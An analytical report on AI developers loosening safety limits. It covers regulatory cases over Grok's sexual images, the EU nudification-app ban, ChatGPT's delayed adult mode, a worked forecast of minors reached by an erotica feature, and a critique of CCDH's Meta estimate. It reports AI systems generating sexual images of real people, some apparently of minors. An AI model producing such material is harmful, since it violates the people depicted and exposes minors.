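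Nine months later, Ofcom was still gathering evidence. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) says the regulator narrowed the case on October 14. Ofcom had found that account holders who had not proved their age could sometimes see pornography on X, and X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom then set aside the duties concerning children's access to harmful material and concentrated on illegal content. It said the age-check problem was not directly connected to the reports about Grok.

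If Ofcom finds that X broke the law, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases, it can ask a court to order internet providers to block X. It must first issue a provisional decision and let X reply, so a penalty for images made in January 2026 could not come until much later.

The investigation has produced some results without a penalty. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that X had met targets agreed with Ofcom for reviewing reports of suspect content more quickly. Ofcom was still worried about how well X handled illegal hate and terrorist material.

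Ofcom's power to investigate also has a large gap. Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the Act doesn't cover images the standalone Grok service makes for one user. That service kept producing explicit images after X had restricted the public account. Lawmakers wrote the Act for platforms where users see each other's posts, so many chat models fall partly or entirely outside it. A developer that loosens a private chat model in Britain may therefore face less regulation than X did, even if the model does more harm.

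#### The European Commission

The European Commission is investigating X under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, none of X's three annual risk reports mentioned Grok as a risk. One report described child sexual abuse material as a problem involving determined adversaries, then rated its spread on X as a low risk.

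Vergnolle, who studied the legal and technical links between Grok and X, argues that the reports should have covered Grok because it is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission agrees, a platform that adds a chat model will have to assess it before problems appear. This would matter most for companies like xAI and Meta, which own both a platform and a chat model.

The Commission had reached no decision by December 3, 2026. It had fined X €120 million in December 2025, but that was for other violations and came before the scandal over Grok's images, so the fine doesn't show how quickly regulators act. Boursorama's *L'UE accepte des mesures correctives de X après l'amende prononcée fin 2025* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the EU accepted X's proposals for correcting those violations.

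Governments also press for looser restrictions. Vergnolle writes that the US administration is pushing Europe to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. The administration also favors models without what it regards as political bias, so a developer could please it by loosening limits on a model's political answers. Few governments, however, have been willing to defend a developer that allows sexual images of real people.

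#### Canada

Canada's privacy commissioner got further than Ofcom or the Commission, publishing a detailed report and obtaining promises of quarterly reports and outside audits. This may be because judging how the companies used people's personal information under privacy law is simpler than deciding whether an entire platform manages its risks well enough.

### The EU ban on nudification apps

The EU also changed its law, and on December 2, 2026, it began to prohibit nudification apps, which remove the clothes from people in photographs.

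In January, 57 members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to confirm that the EU's AI Act already banned nudifying apps, according to the identity verification company Sumsub's *EU Lawmakers Call to Confirm Ban on AI Nudifying Apps* (2026). The Commission had proposed a bill to simplify the Act before the scandal, and lawmakers then added an explicit ban to it. Parliament backed its version of the bill in March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions, as the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* records. Negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed on a text on May 7, and Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the law's entry into force to July 27.

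The whole process took about eleven months, which is fast for EU legislation, and having a bill already under way must have helped. The bill that introduced the ban also postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, giving companies more time to comply. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI ‘nudifier’ apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the outrage over Grok, and the timing supports this.

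The ban covers apps made to undress people in images, as well as systems sold in the EU without reasonable safety measures to prevent such images, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). A developer that loosens the safeguards too far on a general model with an image editor could therefore break the law. The maximum fine is €35 million or, for companies, up to 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*. People can also complain to the authorities or go directly to court.

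The EU law against AI nudifiers should change little for most developers. Markéta Gregorová, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the bill, told Tech Policy Press that most AI providers already have measures against nudified images (*EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*). The law mainly limits what developers can choose to permit in the future.

The EU's ban had little visible effect on dedicated nudification sites on its first day. *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most visited were still accessible from Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

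Mantzarlis also tested ten sites with a realistic picture of a woman or man who doesn't exist, to avoid using anyone's photograph without consent. None rejected the picture because of its content, eight began undressing it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The test doesn't prove that the sites broke the law, because the law protects identifiable people. Most of the sites seemed to rely on asking users to confirm that they had consent, which users can do falsely.

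One day is too short to judge the ban. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they do to keep such apps off their services, and this could make the sites harder to find. At least two of the sites sent photographs to a model they labeled as Qwen. Qwen has open weights, so other sites could run the same model if authorities closed those sites.

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed a new rule and would rather see it enforce the ones it had. The slow progress of the case against X gives that view some support. However, the new ban covers private image tools that a law on social platforms reaches only indirectly, so enforcing the older rules would not have had the same effect.

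### ChatGPT's adult mode

Criticism can also come before developers loosen a safety behavior. In the same post of October 14, 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would let ChatGPT write erotica for age-verified adults starting in December. Critics objected at once, mostly because teenagers might get around the age checks. Altman replied the next day that OpenAI was not "the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films.

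OpenAI then postponed the feature from December to early 2026, and later postponed it again. By September 6, 2026, the feature had no launch date, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026), and ChatGPT's existing restrictions still applied to requests for erotica.

It isn't clear how much the criticism contributed to the delays. OpenAI said it wanted to estimate ages more accurately and had more urgent work. But the age checks mattered so much because people were worried about minors, and by then the company faced lawsuits over the deaths of young users. This gave it a strong reason to wait, whether or not it admits that its critics persuaded it.

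The delay also has a downside for adults who wanted this material and for writers whose fiction ChatGPT refuses to continue. They have been waiting since December 2025 for something OpenAI agreed they should have. Nobody can say how much harm the delay prevented, because no one outside OpenAI has seen how well the age checks work.

Cases like this one also affect forecasts. If developers tend to drop or delay the changes that alarm people most, the changes they release will be milder than the ones they propose. Past releases would then understate the harm from a change pushed through despite strong objections. For the same reason, an announcement is weak evidence that a loosening will happen on time. Altman wrote in his October post that adult mode would arrive within three months, but eleven months later it still had not.

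## A worked forecast for one change

OpenAI never launched adult mode, so there is no data on its effects. But reporting on the plan includes several of the numbers needed for a forecast. The example is a hypothetical chat service about the size of ChatGPT that starts writing sexual text for users it classifies as adults.

### What exactly changes

From launch day, adults can ask for erotic stories and sexual role-play. The service still refuses sexual text about children and still makes no sexual images, audio or video. OpenAI had planned the same text-only limit, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarizes a *Wall Street Journal* report. Software estimates each user's age. Anyone estimated to be under 18 keeps the old restrictions, but an adult placed in that group by mistake can restore full access with a selfie.

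A forecast about "adult mode" in general would be too vague. CIOL expected OpenAI's version to include settings for the model's personality, such as a casual or emoji-rich style. If a company launched those settings without the erotica, two people could disagree about whether the forecast had come true.

A "reversal" here means that, within 90 days of launch, the company stops offering sexual text to most of the adults who had it, for at least a week. Requiring everyone to prove their age would tighten access but would not count as a reversal. The company could reverse the change within hours by treating every user as a minor for this purpose, so technical delays should not affect the forecast much.

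### Reference cases and base rates

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a group of similar cases. Reference-class forecasting starts from the base rate and adjusts for whatever is unusual about the new case. Without that starting point, people tend to give too much weight to the version of a launch that is easiest to imagine.

These nine changes are the deliberate loosenings with the best-known aftermath.

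| Change | Why it fits | Why it doesn't | Tightened within 90 days? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's looser enforcement, from October 2022 | Large service, announced change | Public posts | No |
| X's protections for transgender people, April 2023 | A specific rule dropped | Public posts | No |
| OpenAI's self-harm guidance, May 2024 | Private chats, vulnerable users | Possibly meant to help people in crisis | No |
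| Meta's hateful conduct rules, January 2025 | Very large service | Public posts | No |
| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | Same kind of service | Mostly political and cultural topics | No |
| ChatGPT's orange warnings, February 2025 | Same kind of service | Answers may not have changed | No known reversal |
| ChatGPT's image rules, March 2025 | Output the model used to refuse | Images | No known reversal |
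| Grok's instructions, July 2025 | Chat model | Public replies, disputed cause | Yes, within days |
| Grok's image editing, December 2025 | Sexual content, some apparently of minors | Public images of real people | Partly, after about 15 days |

The comparison excludes GPT-4o's flattery because OpenAI didn't intend it. Replika's removal of erotic role-play was a change in the opposite direction, but it is useful because the company restored the feature to existing users after seven weeks, and a company that withdrew sexual text would face similar complaints. Grok's erotic content, which CIOL notes had been available for some time, might be the closest match, but it can't contribute to a base rate without a measured outcome.

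A tightening followed two of the nine changes within 90 days, a base rate of 22%. If the nine were a random sample of similar changes, the 95% confidence interval would be about 3% to 60%. With 20 tightenings in 90 cases, the rate would be the same, but the interval would narrow to roughly 14% to 32%.

The nine aren't a random sample, either, because scandals get more coverage. Suppose we know of every change that was tightened but only a third of the others. There would then be 21 others instead of seven, and the base rate would be two in 23, or 9%.

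A narrower reference class doesn't help, because only one of the nine cases involved sexual content. xAI tightened that one, which gives a base rate for tightening of 100% from a single case. A forecaster can use a few close matches or a larger number of loose ones, but neither supports a precise number here.

### A range for each term

The harm equation multiplies the number of requests, the share that seek harmful output and the share the model carries out, then adjusts for what people could get elsewhere and for the harm per request. Minors are easier to count than their requests. Each range below is meant to contain the true value nine times out of ten.

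| Term | Meaning here | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | Minors who use the service | 70 million | 100 million | 140 million |
| q | Share who try to get sexual text in the first 90 days | 7% | 20% | 60% |
| p₁ | Share of those who succeed after the change | 6% | 12% | 24% |
| p₀ | Share who would have succeeded under the old rule | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| s | Share who would have got similar text elsewhere | 40% | 80% | 93% |
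| h | Average harm per minor reached | | Unknown | |

Two of the middle values come from reporting on OpenAI. The Decoder reports that about 100 million under-18s use ChatGPT each week, and that the age system at times misclassified about 12% of minors as adults. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* also gives the 12% figure, but both articles took it from the same *Wall Street Journal* report, so the second isn't independent confirmation.

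The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), drawing on the *Financial Times*, reports that the system could misclassify about 10% of users. That figure might include adults taken for minors. The forecast needs a different quantity, the share of minors judged to be adults. The other values in the table are assumptions.

#### Minors wrongly judged adult

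The number of minors reached is N × q × p₁. With illustrative inputs of 50 million minors (N), a 10% error rate (q) and 20% who try the feature (p₁), the result is 1 million. With the reported figures, it is 2.4 million.

| Inputs | Minors | Wrongly judged adult | Try the feature | Minors reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative | 50 million | 10% | 20% | 1.0 million |
| Reported, with 20% still assumed | 100 million | 12% | 20% | 2.4 million |
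| Half as many minors | 50 million | 12% | 20% | 1.2 million |
| Twice as many minors | 200 million | 12% | 20% | 4.8 million |
| Half the error rate | 100 million | 6% | 20% | 1.2 million |
| Twice the error rate | 100 million | 24% | 20% | 4.8 million |
| Half as many try | 100 million | 12% | 10% | 1.2 million |
| Twice as many try | 100 million | 12% | 40% | 4.8 million |
| All three halved | 50 million | 6% | 10% | 0.3 million |
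| All three doubled | 200 million | 24% | 40% | 19.2 million |

Because the inputs are multiplied together, doubling or halving any one of them doubles or halves the forecast. The number of minors is unlikely to be wrong by a factor of two, since doubling it to 200 million would make minors a quarter of the 800 million weekly users that Republic World's *OpenAI Rolls Out Age Prediction to Flag Under‑18 ChatGPT Accounts* reports. The share who would try the feature is less certain and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

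The last two rows exaggerate the uncertainty, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be too high or all be too low. If the errors are independent, we can combine them by squaring the logarithms of their factors, adding the squares and taking the square root. The ranges for N, p₁ and q span factors of about 1.4, 2 and 3 on either side of the middle, so the combined factor is exp(√(ln²1.4 + ln²2 + ln²3)), or about 3.8. That gives a range of roughly 0.6 million to 9 million minors.

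The system may misjudge minors who try the feature more often than other minors, because a 16-year-old who wants sexual text can lie about their age or borrow a parent's account. If it misjudged 24% of those who try, 4.8 million would get through, even if the error rate for all minors were still 12%. But the 12% figure describes an early version of the system, and OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to age prediction* that it uses what it learns after deployment to improve accuracy.

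Some of these minors would have got sexual text anyway. Subtracting the 1% who could already get it from the service leaves 2.2 million. If 80% of those would have found something similar elsewhere, the change adds about 440,000 minors. Uncertainty about s widens the range to between 80,000 and 2.5 million.

Estimating how much harm that would cause is much harder. A 17-year-old who reads one erotic story and a 13-year-old who spends months in a sexual role-play both count as one minor reached. Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted long-term research on intimate chats partly because there was little hard data on their effects. If one in 10,000 of the additional 440,000 minors came to serious harm, there would be 44 cases, but at one in a million there would probably be none. The evidence doesn't rule out either rate, so this forecast predicts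 only exposure and leaves h open.

### What adults gain and lose

Subtracting 100 million minors from 800 million users leaves about 700 million adults. If 20% of them also want to try the feature, that is 140 million people. The share of adults the system misclassifies as minors has not been reported separately, but if The Next Web's 10% applied to them, 126 million could use the feature right away and 14 million would have to prove their age first.

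For each minor reached, about 50 adults would therefore gain access. Most of them would probably gain a little, such as some entertainment or a novel that the model no longer refuses to continue, and a few would gain a lot. Whether the change is worth making depends on how bad the rare harms are, which the ratio doesn't measure.

Some adults would also be worse off. OpenAI's advisers warned that erotic chats could make users, including adults, emotionally dependent on the model. If one in 1,000 of the 126 million adults became seriously dependent, that would be 126,000 people. A forecast that counted only teenagers, the focus of most public criticism of adult mode, could miss much of the harm.

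Base rates also explain why the system classifies so many adults as minors. This table uses assumed error rates of 10% for adults and 12% for minors.

| | Judged adult | Judged minor |
|---|---|---|
| 700 million adults | 630 million | 70 million |
| 100 million minors | 12 million | 88 million |

Under these assumptions, adults hold 44% of the accounts that the system labels as belonging to minors. The system is right about 90% of adults, but adults outnumber minors seven to one. If it misjudged only 1% of adults, that share would fall to 7%.

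Adults whom OpenAI misjudges to be minors lose access to graphic violence and romantic or violent role-play, as well as erotica. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults whom the system had tagged as teenagers, some of whom felt that proving their age invaded their privacy. But OpenAI introduced age prediction in January 2026 without launching adult mode. These restrictions are therefore an effect of permitting sexual text only if a service builds its age-prediction system for that purpose.

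The developer can reduce one error by accepting more of the other. Suppose a stricter cutoff halved the share of minors judged adult, from 12% to 6%, but doubled the share of adults judged minors, from 10% to 20%. It would keep the feature from 1.2 million more minors and make another 14 million interested adults prove their age. Adults can correct the mistake with a selfie, and most minors shouldn't be able to pass that check, so the stricter cutoff is less of a burden on adults than it appears from the raw numbers. The case for it would be weaker if the selfie check were easy to fool or many adults refused to use it.

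### The first day, week and quarter

The closest guide to early scrutiny is ChatGPT for Teens, which OpenAI launched on August 18, 2026. Although it tightened safety behaviors, it drew the same critics to the same age system. By the next afternoon, Tangermann (2026) had published *ChatGPT for Teens Is an Immediate, Dismal Failure*.

More systematic testing took seven weeks. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes tests by a Common Sense Media institute, which ran some of them before the launch. One tester posed as a 13-year-old and talked about self-harm for 15 minutes on an account linked to a parent, and ChatGPT sent the parent no alert. It sent none during longer conversations of up to an hour either. Testers of a sexual text feature could use the same methods, and would probably start on the first day.

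| By the end of | Minors reached | Other events, with the chance of each |
|---|---|---|
| The first day | 120,000 (30,000 to 460,000) | A journalist or tester posing as a minor gets sexual text and publishes the result: 70% |
| The first week | 720,000 (190,000 to 2.8 million) | A regulator or senior official publicly demands an explanation: 50% |
| The first quarter | 2.4 million (0.6 to 9 million) | An outside group publishes a systematic test: 90%. A government opens a formal investigation: 65%. A lawsuit blames the feature for harm to a minor: 25% |

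The forecast assumes that 5% of the minors reached in the quarter arrive on the first day and 30% in the first week. Interest in a new feature can surge early, as it did with Grok's image editor, but that surge was partly due to people seeing each other's pictures. Private text would spread more slowly, and a gradual release would reduce the early numbers further.

The probabilities are judgments, and other forecasters could reasonably differ by 10 or 20 percentage points. Governments opened investigations within weeks of Grok's images, but those images were public and had identifiable victims. The probability of a lawsuit is lower, at 25%, because the Raine family sued more than four months after the alleged harm. It would be even lower if many lawyers weren't already bringing cases against OpenAI.

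None of these events would show how many minors got through. A tester who succeeds once shows that the system can fail, which the forecast already assumes. To check the 2.4 million figure, someone would need the error rate on a random sample of minors whose ages were known and the company's count of accounts that used the feature. The company would have to publish both or let an auditor see them.

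### The chance of a reversal within 90 days

The forecast starts from the base rate of 22%, which falls to about 9% after allowing for changes that nobody heard about. The estimate rises again because this change involves sex and minors, and because a developer in OpenAI's position would already be defending lawsuits over young users' deaths. It then falls somewhat because most of the harm would be private, and the private versions of Grok stayed permissive for months after xAI had restricted the public account. The result is about 15%, though anything from 5% to 35% would be defensible. The chance of some tightening, including a reversal, is around 50%.

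OpenAI's own retreat doesn't seem to justify a much higher number, because it is better evidence about whether a company will launch the feature than about what it does afterwards. According to The Next Web, OpenAI shelved the feature after objections from its staff, advisers and investors, some of whom saw "relatively small upside" in it. TechSpot's *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier* connects the investors' concern to the trouble that Grok had caused xAI. A company that launches the feature has presumably heard such objections and either overruled or answered them.

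A forecaster can check the 15% by listing the events most likely to cause a reversal and estimating the probability of each one separately. The table sorts the possible outcomes by the most serious event in the first 90 days, so each outcome counts only once.

| Most serious event within 90 days | Chance of the event | Chance of reversal if it happens | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A regulator or court in a large market orders the company to stop | 8% | 70% | 5.6% |
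| The company confirms that the feature repeatedly wrote sexual text about children | 12% | 40% | 4.8% |
| A published transcript links the feature to a minor's death or suicide attempt | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |
| None of these | 75% | 4% | 3.0% |
| Total | 100% | | 14.9% |

The total agrees with the estimate from base rates, but someone who already has 15% in mind can adjust the inputs until they fit, which makes the agreement less reassuring. The table is more useful for updating the estimate after launch. The estimate should be below 4% if the 90 days are nearly over and none of the three events has happened, and it should rise to about 70% if a court issues an order in the second week.

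A regulator's order is the strongest trigger because it can leave the company no choice. Replika, for example, removed erotic role-play worldwide after Italy's order. An order limited to one small country might lead to a regional block instead, which wouldn't count as a reversal under the definition used here.

The model is more likely to produce sexual text about children than readers may expect. The Next Web reports that when OpenAI's engineers trained models on data that included sexual material, the models also produced illegal scenarios, such as incest, which were difficult to filter out. According to The Decoder, the company was also struggling to reliably block scenarios involving child sexual abuse. After a single bad output, the developer would probably change its filters. Repeated ones would suggest that it couldn't separate permitted from prohibited material, and it might have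 to withdraw the feature while it retrained the model.

Other observations should change the estimate less. A test in which a few teenagers get through would be embarrassing, but the company expects some errors. If an audit found that the system judged 30% of minors to be adults, the company would probably start requiring proof of age from everyone. This tightening would make a full reversal less likely because it would give the company an alternative.

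A single launch can't show whether 15% was right, since the forecast allows for either a reversal or no reversal. Checking a forecaster's accuracy requires many such predictions, because about 15 of every 100 events given a 15% chance should happen.

### A real forecast: 277 million more harmful posts

The Center for Countering Digital Hate made a much larger prediction in early 2025, soon after Meta relaxed its rules. It estimated that 277 million more harmful posts a year could appear on Facebook and Instagram, as summarized in NYU Tandon's *277 million more harmful posts could flood Facebook and Instagram, study says*.

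#### How CCDH reached the number

*More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025), by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), examined the policies Meta announced on January 7. It concluded that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of the most important areas, such as incitement to violence, hate speech and bullying. In *More Hate, Fewer Protections*, Sherman, Toledo and Garfield (2025) write that CCDH predicted the changes would affect 97% of Meta's enforcement, which, based on Meta's own data, would leave nearly 277 million harmful items unchecked each year.

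If the 97% is a share of the items Meta had been acting on, dividing 277 million by 0.97 implies a total of about 286 million a year. The calculation wouldn't work if the 97% were a share of policy areas, because Meta removes far more content in some areas than in others.

Taken as a prediction of what would happen, the 277 million requires four assumptions:

- Meta's automated systems stop removing anything in the affected areas.
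- Users' reports replace none of those removals.
- Every item Meta used to remove was harmful.
- People go on posting the same amount of harmful material.

The first two assumptions make the number close to a worst case. CCDH's statement that enforcement "could be halted" is a reasonable way to describe a risk, but readers could easily take a headline about 277 million posts as the most likely outcome.

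#### What later data can say

Meta's automatic removals fell by 51% in the six months after the change, according to Ynetnews, so the first assumption, that Meta would stop removing content automatically, was wrong by roughly half. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that removals of hateful content fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025, or 54%, and removals of bullying fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million, or 35%.

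The second was nearly right. User reports rose by only half a million, and reported content often stays up. In an early 2026 test by the Anti-Defamation League, Instagram removed 7% of the 253 accounts and posts that researchers reported, according to Israel National News.

Meta's estimate that 10–20% of its removals had been mistakes contradicts the third assumption. The fourth is uncertain. If people post more hate when they expect looser rules, as may have happened on X, the forecast could be too low in that respect.

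Correcting for known factors lowers the estimate a lot. If automatic removals fell by 51% across everything CCDH had counted, Meta would stop removing about 141 million items a year. If Meta also eliminated every mistaken removal, between 28 and 55 million of those items would have been harmless, leaving roughly 86 to 113 million. This corrected figure is rough and includes posts that Meta now permits but CCDH would still call harmful.

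Even that range depends on an uncertain baseline. Meta's 35 million automatic removals in the six months before the change imply about 70 million a year, a quarter of the 286 million used in the forecast, so the two figures can't cover the same content. The forecast probably included more kinds of violation, or more of Meta's services, than the follow-up did. If the true baseline were 70 million, removals would fall by about 36 million a year before allowing for mistakes.

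#### What later data cannot say

CCDH predicted how many harmful posts would stay up, but nobody has counted them. A drop in removals could mean that Meta missed more, permitted more or had less to remove. CCDH's follow-up counted abusive comments directly, but only those aimed at 100 politicians, who aren't representative of Facebook's users. In the survey by UltraViolet and its partners, 72% of respondents thought harmful content had increased, but they weren't a random sample of Meta's users.

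Meta has reported steady prevalence in most areas, but this doesn't refute the forecast. Meta says Facebook and Instagram carry hundreds of billions of items a quarter, or at least 800 billion a year. An additional 277 million posts would be at most 0.035% of the total. If those posts all fell into one category and got an average number of views, prevalence in that category should have risen noticeably. But if they were spread across several categories, or got fewer views than most posts, the increase could easily be too small to show in Meta's rounded figures.

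Meta's later figures are also hard to compare with its earlier ones because the January 2025 update, as SMEX notes, introduced new definitions and thresholds.

When the forecast came out, Yaël Eisenstat of Cybersecurity for Democracy, a New York University research group, said that without incentives for real transparency, outsiders have "no true idea" of how much dangerous content Meta acts on, whether its software or its users find it. Her objection applies to Meta's defense as much as to CCDH's prediction.

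#### What would have made it checkable

CCDH could have made the forecast much easier to check by settling these points when it published.

| Point to specify | A checkable version |
|---|---|
| Outcome | Posts that break the rules in force in December 2024 and stay up for at least 30 days |
| Scope | Named policies, with Facebook and Instagram counted separately |
| Period | January 7, 2025, to January 6, 2026, compared with the year before |
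| Measurement | Outside reviewers grade random samples of public posts from both periods by the same rules |
| Growth | Both a count and a share of all posts |
| Size | A middle estimate and a range, with the worst case labeled as such |
| Failure | A result below which CCDH would accept that it had been wrong |
| Records | Copies of Meta's reports, saved on the day of the forecast |

The last point matters because Meta's figures have changed before. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) examined Meta's counts of removed images and videos of child sexual exploitation. In the second quarter of 2021, Meta switched to a category that sounded narrower, yet the count jumped. Meta explained this only in a separate document, not in its transparency report, and the researchers found that document through an outside search engine. They add that Meta doesn't archive its old reports.

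Random samples of public posts would be the best measurement, but they are expensive and may need Meta's cooperation. CCDH could have added a second forecast that relied only on published data, for example that automatic removals under three named policies would fall by 40% to 97% in the first six months. The 51% drop is within that range. But that forecast would have covered only Meta's enforcement, not how many people saw something harmful as a result.

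*Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (2023) recommends that Meta report three measures that come closer to answering that question: how long a post stays up before removal, how many people see it in that time, and how much of its potential audience the removal spared. Meta currently counts a removal the same way whether it comes after nearly everyone has seen the post or early enough that it may protect thousands of people. If Meta had published these measures for the periods before and after January 2025, CCDH could have predicted how many more people would see rule-breaking posts, and readers could have checked that prediction against Meta's reports.
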